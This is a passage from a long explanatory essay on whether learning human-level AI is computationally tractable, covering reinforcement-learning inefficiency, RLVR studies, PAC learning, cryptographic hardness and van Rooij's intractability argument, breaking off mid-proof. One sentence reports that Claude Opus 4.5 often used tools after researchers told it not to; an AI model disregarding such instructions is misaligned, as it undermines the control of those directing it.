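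Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses *policy gradients*. The model makes a batch of attempts, and the method then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Each adjustment is estimated from a sample, so it has the same weakness as an estimate of the lottery's average. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a batch of 1,000 will contain no success 99.9 per cent of the time and give almost no information about which way to change the model. The estimate is right on average over many batches, but its typical error in a single batch is about thirty times the quantity being estimated. Every step in a successful attempt also gets the same credit, whether or not it helped, which adds more noise as attempts get longer. This is why some estimates of the compute needed for AGI depend heavily on the horizon, the delay between an action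 and its feedback.

### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian reasoner has to average over every explanation that fits its observations. It often stores its knowledge in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every state of its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of unrestricted shape is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is too.

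These results are consistent with Hoeffding's bound, which does not guarantee that a sample will contain the cases of interest. A computer can easily draw a random case from a network by settling the causes first and then their effects, and 18,400 cases give the probability of any event to within 0.01. But a doctor wants to know how common a disease is among patients with particular symptoms, and a sample of all patients may include none with those symptoms. If a patient has 60 independent findings, each present in half of all patients, only about one simulated case in 10^18 will match.

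The proofs use networks in which finding the matching cases is as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Such a network represents each yes-or-no unknown in the puzzle by a fair coin and has one more variable that is true exactly when the coins solve the puzzle. Once this variable is observed to be true, only solutions remain. If the puzzle has one solution, the probability that the first coin is heads is then either 0 or 1, so any estimate with an error below one half would reveal the first unknown. Repeating this for the other unknowns would solve the puzzle, so a fast method of approximate inference would solve every such puzzle quickly.

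Many cognitive scientists who model thought as Bayesian inference have replied to these results by saying that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reject this as a complete answer. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations, which is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation nearly as probable as the best one, or one whose probability merely exceeds some fixed threshold, however low. They accept that minds probably use inexact methods, and that such methods often run fast and perform well in practice. They argue that these methods do well on a restricted set of inputs, for which the problem was already tractable.

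If so, anyone who claims tractability has to identify the restriction. Kwisthout and colleagues cite *bounded treewidth*, which means roughly that the network is close to being a tree. A computer can then work through it in small overlapping groups of variables and pass a summary from each group to the next. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables in groups of at most 11, this takes on the order of 1,000 × 2^11, or two million, operations, although there are 2^1000 combinations of values. The answer is exact, so the restriction makes the problem tractable without any approximation.

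Plain sampling also works when there are few observations and no extreme probabilities. If every entry in the tables is at least 0.05 and there are three observations, at least one simulated case in 8,000 will match them. About 150 million simulated cases would produce 18,400 matches, which is easy for a modern computer. With 60 observations, the guaranteed rate falls to about one match in 10^78 cases, which is too low to be useful.

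How much this matters for AGI depends on which restrictions hold in the real world. The hardness results cover every possible network, including those built to encode puzzles, and people are bad at such puzzles. If human thought is approximately Bayesian and also tractable, the networks in people's heads must satisfy some restriction that makes this possible, and an artificial learner could use it too. But nobody has shown which restriction that is. The same disagreement about approximation arises for whole minds, since van Rooij and colleagues claim that their proof also covers AI whose behaviour is only approximately human.

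### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Language models are a practical example of how a strong prior helps a learner that gets feedback only at the end. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers train a *base model* to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they have the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and reward correct results.

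Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared how much information pre-training and RLVR supply in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, each token could supply up to about 16 bits to an untrained model, but it supplies about 3 bits for most of training because the model can already partly predict it. In RLVR, a model may generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then receive only a signal of whether its answer was right. That signal carries at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. On longer tasks, where Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, it carries at most a millionth of a bit per token. Training on long tasks therefore supplies something like a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computation.

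An attempt yields the maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. If the model almost always fails, another failure is expected and so provides much less information. The silent lock is the extreme case. Its combination contains only 66 bits, as much as about 22 tokens of text supply at 3 bits each, but a blind attempt yields about 7 × 10^−19 bits, so collecting all 66 takes about 10^20 attempts. A task can therefore require very few bits but a huge number of attempts to get them. A better prior makes each attempt more informative.

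Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, that a model may not absorb all the information it receives, and that a reward for partial success could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He guesses that the shortage of information will reduce breadth more than depth. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of Go and Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects language models to improve in the areas their developers train them on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that pre-training gave them. That would be a problem for AGI in particular, which requires breadth, but he presents it as a hypothesis.

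So far the low ratio has not stopped progress on long tasks. Ord cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, in which OpenAI's model o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is the most its tasks can measure reliably. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of this improvement came from rewards at the end of long attempts.

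Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark data to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from letting a finished model think for longer. He finds that an improvement that takes 100 times more computation when the model is in use takes about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Companies could make such large increases because they started from a very low base, and he expects further ones to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both sides' figures concern further progress with current methods, so they don't establish a lower bound on the computation that learning requires.

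### New solutions or sharper old ones

If a learner has to succeed sometimes before it can improve, RLVR should mostly reinforce what the base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

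They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models after RLVR. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Two other trained models did particularly well on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They started nearly 30 per cent ahead of their base models, but also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

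A base model might do this by guessing, because an answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and, leaving out one ambiguous case, for five of six AIME problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where guesswork is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, training a model on the output of a stronger one widened that range.

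However, whether the base model already "has" a solution is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random token choices would eventually produce a correct solution. Their finding is interesting because a few hundred attempts were enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes an argument on the same side that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's abilities because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. But language models normally give every token some probability above zero, so hardly any sequence is strictly outside it. The size of the probability matters, because a learner can find a solution with a probability of 1 in 100 by sampling but has no realistic chance of finding one with a probability of 1 in 10^20.

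*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues instead that rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct reasoning. If so, comparing only final answers can miss an improvement. The manual checks by Yue and colleagues limit how much of their result this could explain, but those checks covered only a few dozen problems.

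Later studies examined problems near the limit of what the base model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempt gives the method nothing to reinforce, although the model most needs to learn from these problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training can make the model worse on problems it rarely solves. If the early batches contain no correct attempt, training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples the right one. Sampling often fails when the value lies in rare cases, and here training also makes those cases rarer.

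There is also evidence of real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, both on a separate benchmark and among problems like those used in training, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised the number of difficult problems solved within 256 attempts above the base model's. The paper says the base model cannot solve the newly solved problems at all, but the test does not establish this, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row more than three quarters of the time.

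*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. But most reasoning features were already in the base model, and training only strengthened them.

The table for the combination lock suggests how both sides could be right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", meaning that the probability of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Training on problems the model can already solve makes it more reliable at each step, which makes longer chains feasible. On a lock of 100 steps, raising the probability of success at each step from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the expected number of attempts from 38,000 to fewer than three. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the number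 from 10^30 to 38,000. Neither change gives the learner a new kind of step, but the second lets it solve a problem that was previously infeasible.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that small changes are enough. The researchers let a base model write its own solutions, but substituted the RL-trained model's first choice of token at the roughly 4 per cent of positions where the two models' first choices differed. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the mixture solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did. Making the base model's likely outputs more likely did not consistently recover the gain on AIME problems, which counts against the view that training only sharpens what the base model already does. If most of the benefit comes from a small number of decisions, it is less surprising that so few bits of reward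 can produce it.

All of this depends on the base model's prior. Pre-training produces a model that already solves some problems, and reinforcement learning then helps it solve more, though researchers still dispute how many. If the same method started with a model that produced random text, it would face something close to the silent lock. The survey similarly concludes that reinforcement learning improves a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. The argument about AGI depends on how far a sequence of such extensions can go, which is still an open question. Training on intermediate steps is one way to keep each extension small.

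### Success at each step

The *Diligent Learner*, a theoretical model of reasoning that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2025, gets feedback during the search instead of only at the end. A language model proposes one step at a time, a validator checks it, and the model goes back if it has gone wrong. Let γ be the probability that a proposed step is good. For a task of at most T steps and a permitted failure probability δ, the search takes on the order of T·log(T/δ)/γ proposals. With 1,000 steps, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 100,000 proposals, compared with 10^1000 blind trials without a validator. The guarantee assumes that γ stays above some constant however deep into the task the model goes. If γ halved at every step, the number of proposals would again grow exponentially with the number of steps.

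*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a test to measure γ. The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. At each stage it sees the terms found so far and 32 new examples of inputs and outputs, and it has to name the three variables, out of twelve, that make up the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The model needs both the examples and the earlier terms, because the earlier terms scramble the outputs so that they look random on their own, and the earlier terms alone give no information about the next one. A simple procedure solves each stage by removing the effect of the known terms, keeping the examples whose remaining output is 1, and finding the variables that equal 1 in all of them.

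Small models did badly even though this procedure is short. The researchers tested four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 or 30 billion parameters. The weakest did no better than guessing at any depth, and even the best model's accuracy fell sharply at about 15 earlier terms and approached the level of guessing beyond that. The leading models of January 2026 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) did much better. When they could run programs, their success rate stayed close to 100 per cent even with 127 earlier terms. It dropped substantially when the researchers told them not to use tools, except for Claude Opus 4.5, which often used them anyway. In a later version of the paper, the researchers add that extra turns do not restore a model's accuracy once it can no longer execute code. Koplow and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model with tools only has to specify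 the calculation, and a program carries it out.

These results are encouraging for the Diligent Learner, but the sample for the leading models is very small. Each model answered 60 questions, ten for each combination of three depths and two conditions. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 90.5 per cent. At that rate, a chain of 127 steps would need about 140 proposals if each step were checked, but without checking it would succeed only about three times in a million.

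The check can also require most of the computation. As Koplow and colleagues explain, checking whether a partly reconstructed circuit can still lead to a correct solution typically takes time that grows faster than exponentially with the number of components. Their test avoids this because the program that generates each formula also has access to the formula's next term. A real task needs another source of feedback. Tests can provide it for some software, and proof checkers can provide it for formal mathematics, but a scientist choosing a line of research may wait years to find out whether the first step was right.

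## What has been proved about learning problems that are hard to compute

The premise that no shortcut exists covers every possible method, so testing particular models cannot establish it. Since the 1980s, computational learning theorists have proved that whole families of methods cannot solve some learning problems efficiently. Their theorems differ in the learners they cover and the assumptions they make, so a result about one kind of learner may not apply to another.

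### Examples and computation

Valiant's definition of learning is now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. It must do this for every unknown function in a given class and every unknown distribution of inputs (Nanashima, 2023, *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland*). An efficient learner does so in polynomial time.

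The number of examples is the easier resource to bound. If a finite class H contains the correct function, then any hypothesis in H that fits all the examples will do, provided that their number m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

This formula generalizes the earlier calculation for a class of 2^1000 programs. The chance that some hypothesis with error above ε fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm), and the formula gives an m large enough to keep this chance below δ.

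For all programs of up to 1,000 bits, 99 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent confidence, the formula again gives about 70,000 examples. Doubling the length to 2,000 bits raises this to 139,000 but squares the number of runs that exhaustive search needs. The obstacle for short programs is therefore computation rather than data. Long programs may also need far more data. A neural network with 60 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes about 10^12 bits to write down, for which the formula gives 7 × 10^13 examples, although fewer may be enough.

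Checking whether a fast program fits 70,000 examples takes only 70,000 runs, so the search for one is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P = NP, a computer could therefore efficiently learn every function that some small, fast program computes, as Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in 1987. Any proof that such learning is intractable for every method would also prove that P ≠ NP. Hardness theorems avoid having to prove P ≠ NP by assuming something unproved or by covering only some methods.

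### Hypotheses of a prescribed form

In *proper* learning, the learner's hypothesis must come from the same class as the function it is trying to learn. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant is employed and has no debts, or owns a house and is over 40. Rules of this form have two lists of conditions, and an applicant must meet every condition on at least one list. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that learning such rules properly is NP-hard.

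The difficulty disappears if the learner may express the rule differently. The bank's rule is equivalent to four requirements that must all hold: employed or owns a house; employed or over 40; no debts or owns a house; and no debts or over 40. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are only about 20,000 possible requirements with at most two alternatives. The learner starts with all of them and crosses out any requirement that an approved applicant fails. The remaining requirements form an accurate rule, and the procedure is fast.

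This is *improper* learning, in which the hypothesis may take any form that a computer can evaluate efficiently. It takes more data because the learner chooses from a larger class. By the formula, 22,000 examples would be enough to learn a two-list rule to 99 per cent accuracy. The crossing-out method needs 1.4 million, about sixty times as many, but it makes an NP-hard problem easy to compute.

The best-known theorem about training neural networks also concerns a network of fixed form. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network of three units, two of which read the inputs and pass their results to the third. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. In 1988 they proved that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether any choice of weights makes this network fit a given set of examples. The theorem covers perfect fits, worst-case examples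 and networks of a fixed shape. Blum and Rivest also described a network that is hard to train but becomes easier when the engineer switches to a more powerful representation. Engineers today rarely insist on the smallest network that could do a task, so the theorem is weak evidence about the difficulty they face.

### Functions built to be unpredictable

For improper learners, the main evidence of hardness comes from cryptography. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a *pseudorandom function*, a family of functions from which a short secret key selects one. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell the selected function's outputs from coin flips. As Nanashima recounts, Valiant observed in 1984 that such functions make learning hard. A learner that predicted new outputs better than chance could distinguish them from coin flips, so no efficient learner can beat chance, whatever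 form its hypothesis takes and even if it can choose its own inputs.

A concrete example is the function that labels each 128-bit input with the first bit of its encryption under the widely used cipher AES, with a fixed 128-bit key. A phone that has the key can compute a label in a tiny fraction of a second. By the formula, about 9,200 examples determine the function to within 1 per cent. But no published attack on the full cipher is much faster than trying all 2^128 keys. Trying them all, at one operation per key, would take more than 500 billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If AES is as secure as cryptographers believe, all four premises of the argument against learning hold for this function.

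Michael Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to much simpler functions in 1989. They assumed that certain problems, such as decrypting RSA messages without the private key, are infeasible. Anyone with a public key can encrypt messages to produce as many examples as they like, each pairing an encrypted message with one bit of the original. A learner that generalised from these examples could decrypt other people's messages. They used this idea to show that logical formulas and shallow networks of threshold units are hard to learn, even for improper learners.

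These results are stronger than proofs of NP-hardness in that they apply to typical keys, not only the worst ones. But they need stronger assumptions, because one-way functions might not exist even if P ≠ NP. Their main limitation as evidence about AGI is that they concern functions designed to be hard to predict, and an AGI need not break ciphers. The theorems rule out a single efficient learner that can learn every fast program, but the programs behind human abilities may be much easier to learn.

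A learner that outputs probabilities can also handle data with an unpredictable component. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, considers a generator that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, a predictor with unlimited computation could work out the seed and then predict almost the whole string. Fortnow proves that any efficient model that fits such data at least as well as coin flips do must be almost identical to coin flips. The theorem requires that the model never give any string an extremely small probability, a condition he argues neural networks normally meet. Such a model treats whatever it cannot compute as chance, which Fortnow considers a strength because it lets the model represent a complex world without working out every cause.

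### Parity, with and without errors

The parity problem shows how much the difficulty of learning depends on details. The learner has to find a secret set of positions in a string of n bits, out of 2^n possible sets. It is given example strings, each labelled 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise.

Without errors in the labels, this is easy. Take n = 3 and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the secret set and 0 for the others. Suppose the string 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, these examples are three equations:

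- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and third together give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret set consists of the first and third positions. The same method, Gaussian elimination, works for any n. According to the forum post *The subset parity learning problem*, about 2n random examples are almost certainly enough, and the number of steps grows at most as n^3. For n = 1,000, that is 2,000 examples and about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, even though there are about 10^301 candidate sets.

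Now suppose one label in ten is wrong. A few thousand examples still determine the secret set, but elimination fails because it adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. The probability that a sum of 500 labels is correct exceeds one half by less than 1 in 10^48. The learner could instead pick 1,000 examples at random, but the chance that all their labels are correct is 0.9^1000. It would therefore need about 6 × 10^45 attempts, the same number as for the lock with 1,000 steps and a prior that is right nine times in ten.

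Better methods exist for learning linear functions from noisy data, but the number of steps they need still grows almost exponentially, roughly as 2^(n/log n). Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. The evidence that there isn't one is that many people have looked and failed, and that cryptographers trust the problem to be hard. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) mentions that several cryptographic constructions rely on its difficulty.

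### Learners that use only averages

Learning parity from correctly labeled examples is easy with Gaussian elimination but infeasible for a large family of other methods, and the proof of infeasibility relies on no unproved assumption. Kearns defined the family in 1993 while looking for learners that tolerate wrong labels. A learner in this family makes *statistical queries* instead of seeing individual examples. Each query requests the average of some quantity over all examples, and the answer is accurate only to within a tolerance τ.

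We can see why these learners fail by writing the labels as +1 and −1. The learner chooses a function g(x) with values between −1 and 1 and asks for the average of g(x) times the label, which is the correlation between g and the secret parity function. (Queries that ignore the labels reveal nothing about the secret.) Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of g's correlations with all 2^n parity functions therefore add up to at most 1, which means that at most 1/τ² of the functions can have a correlation with g larger than τ in absolute value. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so an answer of zero rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

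With a tolerance of 0.001, about the precision that a million examples allow, each query rules out at most a million candidates. For n = 1,000 there are 10^301 candidates, so the learner needs about 10^295 queries. Finding part of the secret set doesn't help. If the set has 500 positions and the learner has found 499 of them, its predictions are still right only half the time, so it can't tell that it is close, even though the examples contain all the information it needs.

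Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, resembles a statistical-query learner because it changes each weight according to an average over a batch of examples. The post *The subset parity learning problem* argues, more by intuition than by proof, that no network of polynomial size can learn a random parity function by gradient descent in polynomial time, whatever its design, and that even 51 per cent accuracy is exponentially unlikely. This lower bound applies only when the gradients are averages over large batches or are imprecise for some other reason, although the post claims it for every batch size. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that with very small batches, a specially designed network can learn parity by gradient descent, along with anything else that an efficient method can learn. The training process in effect runs that method inside the network,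 though nobody trains practical networks this way.

The lower bound also requires a large secret set. If the set has only three positions out of 1,000, there are 166 million candidates, and a learner can check each with one query. Extra labels for intermediate steps can make even large parities easy to learn.

The result limits what a network can learn from parity examples alone. According to the post, it should not be read as a limit on what a trained model can do. A language model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks may recognise the problem and find the secret set by solving the equations, or by writing a program that solves them, without changing its weights. The leading models in Koplow and colleagues' test did something similar when they ran programs to reconstruct a hidden formula.

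### What would follow if cryptography were impossible

If one-way functions exist, some functions that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn. Conversely, if they do not exist, there is an efficient general-purpose learner that succeeds on typical problems but need not succeed on the worst ones. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin announced a result of this kind in 1990 without a detailed proof. Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton proved a version for PAC learning in 1993, and Hirahara and Nanashima worked out the original idea and extended it to many kinds of learning.

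Their learner is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. It is based on a machine that draws random bits, runs them as a program for at most t steps and prints the output. If one-way functions do not exist, a computer can efficiently reverse this machine, or any other efficient process that takes random bits as input, by taking a typical output and drawing at random from the inputs that would have produced it. The learner does this with the data seen so far and gets a random program that prints them, with shorter programs more likely, as in Solomonoff's method. It then runs this program a little further and uses the next symbol as its prediction, instead of summing over all programs as Solomonoff's method does.

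The learner needs little data. Suppose the source has a hidden state of s bits, and the predicted probabilities should be within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of the steps. Then the number of observations the learner needs grows as s/(ε²δ). For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million times a constant.

The learner's running time grows exponentially with the *computational depth* of the source's hidden information, which is high when the information has a short description but every short program takes very long to produce it. Efficient random processes almost never produce deep strings, so on typical problems the learner runs in polynomial time. But the description of the source also has some depth. This depth is constant, but Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that it could be huge, so the learner, like Levin search, could be tractable and still infeasible.

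Most specialists believe that one-way functions exist and therefore that no such learner does. This belief has limited consequences for AGI, because general-purpose learning fails if there is even one efficient source that no efficient learner can learn. Ciphers would be such sources even if all human behaviour were easy to learn. The nonexistence of one-way functions would not settle the question either. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether Hutter's ideal agent would then have an efficient version, because choosing the best action involves optimisation problems that could still be hard.

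In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) assume instead that a computer could efficiently approximate the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. They prove that it could then predict every source that is itself an efficient program, in time polynomial in the source's running time.

They also prove, without relying on any assumption, that an efficient program can predict a source's next bit to some fixed accuracy exactly when efficient programs can compress the source's output, block by block, to nearly the theoretical minimum. A single explicit family of algorithms then predicts as well as any efficient method can, though these algorithms may be too slow to use. Whether a particular source is learnable therefore depends on how well efficient programs can compress its output. For a source such as human text, this cannot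 be determined from proofs about ciphers, but measurements of actual compression are relevant.

### Learning short programs

In 1991 Ker-I Ko studied how hard it is to learn programs in general, that is, to decide whether any program within a given size limit and time limit fits all of a given set of labelled examples. Ko could not show that this problem is NP-hard, and he proved that the most common type of argument in complexity theory cannot show it. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, used another type of argument to prove that the problem is NP-hard.

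His theorem concerns inputs of n bits with labels of 0 or 1, and a size limit of s bits. It is NP-hard, even for methods that make random choices, to tell apart two situations:

- An efficient program of s bits gives the correct label for every example.
- No program of up to s·n^α bits does noticeably better than guessing, even with unlimited running time.

The exponent α is 1/(log log n)^c for some constant c, so it shrinks slowly as n grows. "Noticeably" can mean by a very small amount here, because in the second situation a program's advantage over guessing is almost exponentially small in n. The theorem therefore covers learners that need only produce a poor approximation, as long as their output stays within the size limit.

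The proof turns a puzzle about opening a safe into a learning problem. A rule specifies which groups of people may open the safe together, and the puzzle is to find the smallest such group. Finding a group close to the smallest is already NP-hard. Hirahara gives each person a long random string as a key. For each example, he splits the label into shares, one per person, so that the shares of any permitted group reveal the label and the shares of any other group reveal nothing. He then hides the shares in the input so that a short program can read a person's share only if it contains that person's key. Random keys cannot be compressed, so a short program that predicts the labels has to contain the keys of some permitted group. A short enough program therefore exists only if a small enough group does, and anyone who could detect whether such a program exists could solve the puzzle.

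A program that contains everybody's keys also predicts every label, and it is easy to find. The labels depend on the inputs through the same type of equations as in the parity problem, so Gaussian elimination produces a hypothesis that fits. Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether that hypothesis can be compressed into a small program. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the hypothesis's length but remains polynomial. A learner that may output somewhat larger programs can therefore efficiently learn the functions that Hirahara uses to prove hardness.

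The size limit is restrictive in practice as well as in theory. With inputs of 65,536 bits, the factor n^α would be 16 if c were 1 and 2 if c were 2. These figures are illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows, but a modern neural network may well exceed the size of the shortest adequate program by a much larger factor. The size limit also matters for van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof that AGI by learning is intractable, because that proof relies on Hirahara's theorem.

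Raising the factor is a major open problem. Hirahara shows that a factor of 1.01n would be enough to prove that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard on average. Complexity theorists have failed to prove this for decades. Their failure is less surprising given a 2008 result by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao, who showed that the usual kinds of translation between problems cannot prove improper PAC learning NP-hard unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false.

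*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) shows how close such theorems come to cryptography. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. The paper studies the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that predicts most of the labels. How hard this is depends on how the permitted error compares with ℓ, which is roughly the number of bits of outside help a sampler with unlimited time needs to draw each example. Estimating the length to within a factor slightly below ℓ is NP-hard, and it is hard on average exactly when NP is. Estimating it to within a factor of a large constant times ℓ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

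Closing the small gap that remains between the two factors would show that Pessiland is impossible, but Hirahara and Nanashima warn that this may be harder than it looks, because the puzzle behind their proof is probably not NP-hard at the larger factor. Their result makes the relation between learning and cryptography more precise, but it still concerns the length of the shortest program and does not extend NP-hardness to learners that may output programs of any polynomial length.

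Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) prove in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* that improper PAC learning is NP-hard if two unproved assumptions hold. They describe an unconditional proof as currently out of reach. The first assumption is that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from. The second is that no single system for proving logical truths is nearly as efficient as every other system. Under these assumptions, it is NP-hard to distinguish data that a circuit of size s fits perfectly from data on which no circuit, even one whose size exceeds every fixed power of s, does noticeably better than guessing.

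This removes the size limit that restricts Hirahara's theorem, but it adds little to the case against AGI. The two assumptions together imply that one-way functions exist, and it was already known that if one-way functions exist, improper learners cannot feasibly learn some functions. The new theorem adds that improper learning is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Like other NP-hardness results, it concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether the data an AGI would learn from are among the hard cases.

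## The claimed proof that human-level AI by learning is intractable

Hirahara proved his theorem with functions whose inputs hide secret keys, and these functions have no obvious connection to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless used the theorem in 2024 to argue that machine learning cannot produce a human-like mind in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, the no-shortcut premise holds for AGI itself, because their argument covers every learning method.

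"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues against the claim that AGI is inevitable and near. It accepts computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore accepts that some algorithm behaves as people do. But it denies that an engineer could find that algorithm.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in that situation. A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that is human-like in situation s.

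Dr. Ingenia has to produce a program A, at most K bits long, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A behaves acceptably in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours blindly, assuming for simplicity that every situation has the same number of acceptable behaviours. She only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both δ and ε may be tiny, but they must be *non-negligible*, which means that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

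This is a very low bar. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, the smallest permitted value is one in a million. If half of all behaviours were acceptable in each situation, Dr. Ingenia would succeed if one in a million attempts produced a program that behaves acceptably 50.0001 per cent of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they make it easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real engineers train on text from the internet without knowing who wrote it or in what situation. An adequate program is guaranteed to exist. Dr. Ingenia may use any machine-learning method, present or future, "magically and at no cost". She also chooses the class of candidate programs, as long as it can express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines. Every program in the class may run in polynomial time, so any difficulty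 comes from finding the right one rather than running it. Since real engineers work under worse conditions, van Rooij and colleagues regard the difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's problem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineers' problem.

### The proof step by step

A proof of hardness translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one, as with the parent's schedule and the child's map. Here the known problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies random examples of n-bit inputs with one-bit labels, a number k, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

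1. Some efficient program of at most k bits gives the correct label for every input.
2. No program of at most k bits is correct with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), however long it runs.

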